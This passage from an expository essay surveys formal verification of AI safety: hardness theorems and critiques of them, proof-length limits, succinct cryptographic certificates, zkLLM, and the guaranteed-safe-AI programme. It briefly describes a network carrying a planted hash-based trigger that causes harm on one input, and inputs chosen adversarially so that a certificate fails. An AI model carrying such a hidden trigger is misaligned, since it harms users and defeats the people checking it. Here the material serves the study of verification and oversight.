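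Bergsträßer and colleagues' argument uses transformers that count to enormous numbers. The shortest text such a transformer accepts can have 2^(2^n) symbols, or about four billion for n = 5, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in n. If we allow only texts no longer than the network's size, the text itself is a short certificate and the problem is again in NP. They suggest looking for classes of transformers that cannot encode such counters and may be easier to verify.

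### From all networks to one

Yao's main theorem about verification has the same form as the result about ReLU networks. He turns a formula with m variables into a policy that acts safely on an input exactly when the formula is true for that input. The policy is always safe if and only if the formula is always true, so verifying such policies is coNP-complete. Allowing an error rate below 2^−m makes no difference, because one bad input out of 2^m already exceeds it. But the theorem is about formulas in general, and particular policies can still have short safety proofs. If the formula is "A or not A", the policy has a ten-line safety proof, however long A is.

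Yao defends his focus on the worst case by arguing that capable AI systems seek out edge cases. That is a good reason to consider the worst input, which a safety proof already does by covering every input. But his argument is not a reason to consider the worst network, which is what the hardness theorem is about.

Two of Yao's other theorems fail. One states that verifying a policy with a cryptographic trigger requires a circuit of exponential size. Yao measures the difficulty by the size of the smallest circuit that correctly determines whether that one policy is safe, but the answer for a single policy is fixed, so a tiny circuit can output it without checking anything. The policy also misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so a few random tests would expose it.

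The other theorem states that the safe settings of a network's weights have measure zero, which would mean that randomly chosen weights are never safe. The proof changes the weights slightly to push the safety margin below the required value. This works if the margin is exactly at that value, but if the margin is larger, a small enough change leaves the network safe.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, states that every sound verifier has a complexity threshold beyond which it cannot certify policy-compliant systems. Taken literally, this repeats Chaitin's refuted principle. A network with random weights can be arbitrarily complex, but if its output is clamped at 1, the same short argument proves that the output never exceeds 1.

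Pérez-Acle proves a weaker result, that for every sound verifier of n bits there is a safe program of about n bits that the verifier never certifies. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety that the verifier would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the program would find it and perform the action, so the verifier would be unsound. Since the verifier is sound, there is no such certificate, and the program searches forever and never performs the action. But this argument proves the program safe in a few lines by assuming that the verifier is sound, and a stronger verifier that includes this assumption can do the same.

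Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, and Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, also draw broad conclusions from worst-case hardness. Großmann (2026) is more careful in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He considers a general solution infeasible but notes that these results do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify.

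To show that a particular network has no short safety proof, we would have to choose a theory and a maximum length, then show that no text up to that length proves the network safe in that theory. If the theory weren't fixed, someone could add the network's safety as an axiom and prove it in one line. For PA and the networks that encode formulas, a superpolynomial lower bound on proof length would also give one for Frege systems, and logicians have tried for decades to prove such a bound without success.

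### Programs that are easy to check

A verifier doesn't have to recognise every safe program. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that contains everything it is obliged to admit and nothing that is forbidden. Linux works this way when users load small programs into its core. Its eBPF verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, and it rejects some safe ones.

A fast checker that is never wrong must reject some programs without determining whether they are safe. Suppose programs may run for at most T steps. One can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers early enough for the program to do this within T steps is wrong about it, so a checker that always answers correctly needs about T steps for this program.

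Such programs seem to be rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle examined all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, and sound methods settled whether 98.2% of them were safe. But a trained model isn't a random four-instruction program, and there are several reasons not to assume it is an easy case.

Training rewards networks for performing well, not for being easy to prove things about. Proofs can also be long when nobody designed the problem to be hard. For example, resolution needs exponentially long refutations for random 3-CNF formulas. Even in tiny trained networks, weights without visible structure made proofs longer or bounds looser.

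A capable model can also carry out computations that its users describe. Suppose a prompt contains a formula and asks the model to print a password if it finds a satisfying assignment. If the model complies, whether it prints the password may depend on whether the formula is satisfiable. Proving that the password never appears in the output is much easier if a filter removes it from every output, because the proof then doesn't depend on what the model computed.

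Someone might also have planted a trigger. A small part of a large network could apply a cryptographic hash function to the input and cause harm only if the result is a certain string. If no input produces that string, the network is safe, but there may be no practical way to prove it.

Attackers can also choose inputs for which a certificate fails. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a certificate about how much editing a text changes its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. The underlying law is sound for every text, but its side condition held for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries.

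### Short certificates for long proofs

Cryptography can make even a very long proof quick to check. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to do this by having a prover and a checker exchange messages. The prover first rewrites the proof in a redundant format that spreads the errors in any false proof through much of the text, so a checker who reads a few random places will probably find one. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem guarantees that such formats exist.

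The prover must not be able to change the text after learning which places the checker will read:

- The prover applies a hash function to each piece of the text, then to pairs of the results, and so on until one short value is left. The prover sends this value, the root.
- The checker picks random places.
- The prover sends the pieces at those places, along with the hashes that connect them to the root.

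To cheat, the prover would have to find two inputs with the same hash, which is infeasible if the hash function is good. In 1994, Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages by using a hash of the root to choose which places to check. He called the result a computationally sound proof, and researchers now also call such certificates succinct arguments.

The hashes take up far less space than the rewritten text. If the text has 2^60 pieces, connecting one piece to the root takes 60 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the hashes for 100 places take up about 190 kilobytes. For comparison, the two-petabyte proof about colourings has about 2^54 bits before rewriting.

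A certificate can even be much smaller than the network it is about, because the statement can identify the weights by their hash. Such a certificate gives weaker certainty than an ordinary proof does, because certificates for false statements exist. Finding one should take more computing power than anyone has, but this depends on unproven assumptions about hash functions.

Someone still has to find the long proof and process all of it. If the only known proof requires checking every possible input to a language model, there will be no certificate.

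For language models, researchers have so far used succinct arguments mainly to certify individual computations. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports certifying a run of a model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes, with a certificate of less than 200 kilobytes. A customer can use such a certificate to check that a company ran the model it advertised, but the certificate covers only one input and does not show that the output is safe.

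Covering all inputs would require certifying a different computation, such as the program that Gross and colleagues run on a network's weights to bound its accuracy. Certifying that program's run would make its trace quick to check, but would not tighten a vacuous bound.

### What should the proof establish?

A proof needs a formal specification, and nobody has one for most of what people mean by "safe". Yao argues that the rules of safe behaviour are so numerous and arbitrary that no feasible network could store them. He gives no estimate of their size, and it isn't obvious that they would be too large. A hundred million pages of rules, at 2,000 characters a page, would take up 200 gigabytes, a tenth of the space that a trillion 16-bit weights need.

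Arbitrary rules make proofs longer because no general law covers them, so the proof has to deal with each one separately. If checking a rule took 1,000 passes over the weights, checking a billion rules would take a trillion passes, still less than 2% of the computation for training. But nobody knows how to state most of these rules formally, let alone check them.

Großmann distinguishes three difficulties. People disagree about which values an AI system should follow. Even after they agree, it is hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. Their values also change, partly because of AI. He illustrates unknown consequences with an imagined AI system that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. This seems harmless until a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar interaction.

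*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* proves that reaching agreement on many objectives takes a great deal of communication, no matter how much computing power is available. It concludes that people have to reduce or prioritise the objectives instead of trying to encode all human values.

Narrow specifications avoid much of this. "The program never sends an email without the user's approval" is short and precise, although an approved email can still do harm. Another option is to define harm using a second network. The specification is then formal, but it must include the second network's weights. The proof would also show only that the second network classifies the outputs as harmless, and that classification could be wrong.

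### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to design AI systems around proofs from the start. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a far more intelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. People would not have to trust the AI that finds a proof, since a simple program can check the proof.

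*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (David Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) turned the idea into a framework with three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm, and it holds relative to the world model.

Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about models of the world rather than the world itself. To prove that a machine will never produce a dangerous molecule, for example, one would need a far better model of human biology than any that exists, and accurate data about the present state of the world. And a proof about a physical device is worth little if someone can tamper with the device, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

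One reply is that a proof can often avoid the difficult science. If a DNA synthesiser makes only sequences from an approved list, the proof has to cover the machine's controls, not the human body. Experts still have to get the list right, but they already face that problem. A world model can also be deliberately cautious, just as engineers design bridges for heavier loads than they expect.

I find this convincing when an AI system can do harm only through a few channels that a simple device can control. I find it much less convincing for a system that talks to millions of people, because its advice can do harm through anything they decide to do.

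The British government's research agency ARIA has backed this approach with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI. Finding proofs has become much easier since 2024, now that AI models prove major open conjectures. But as of late 2026, no leading language model seems to have a certificate of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe. Better theorem provers may change that, but we cannot use them to check whether a world model is accurate or whether a specification leaves out something important.
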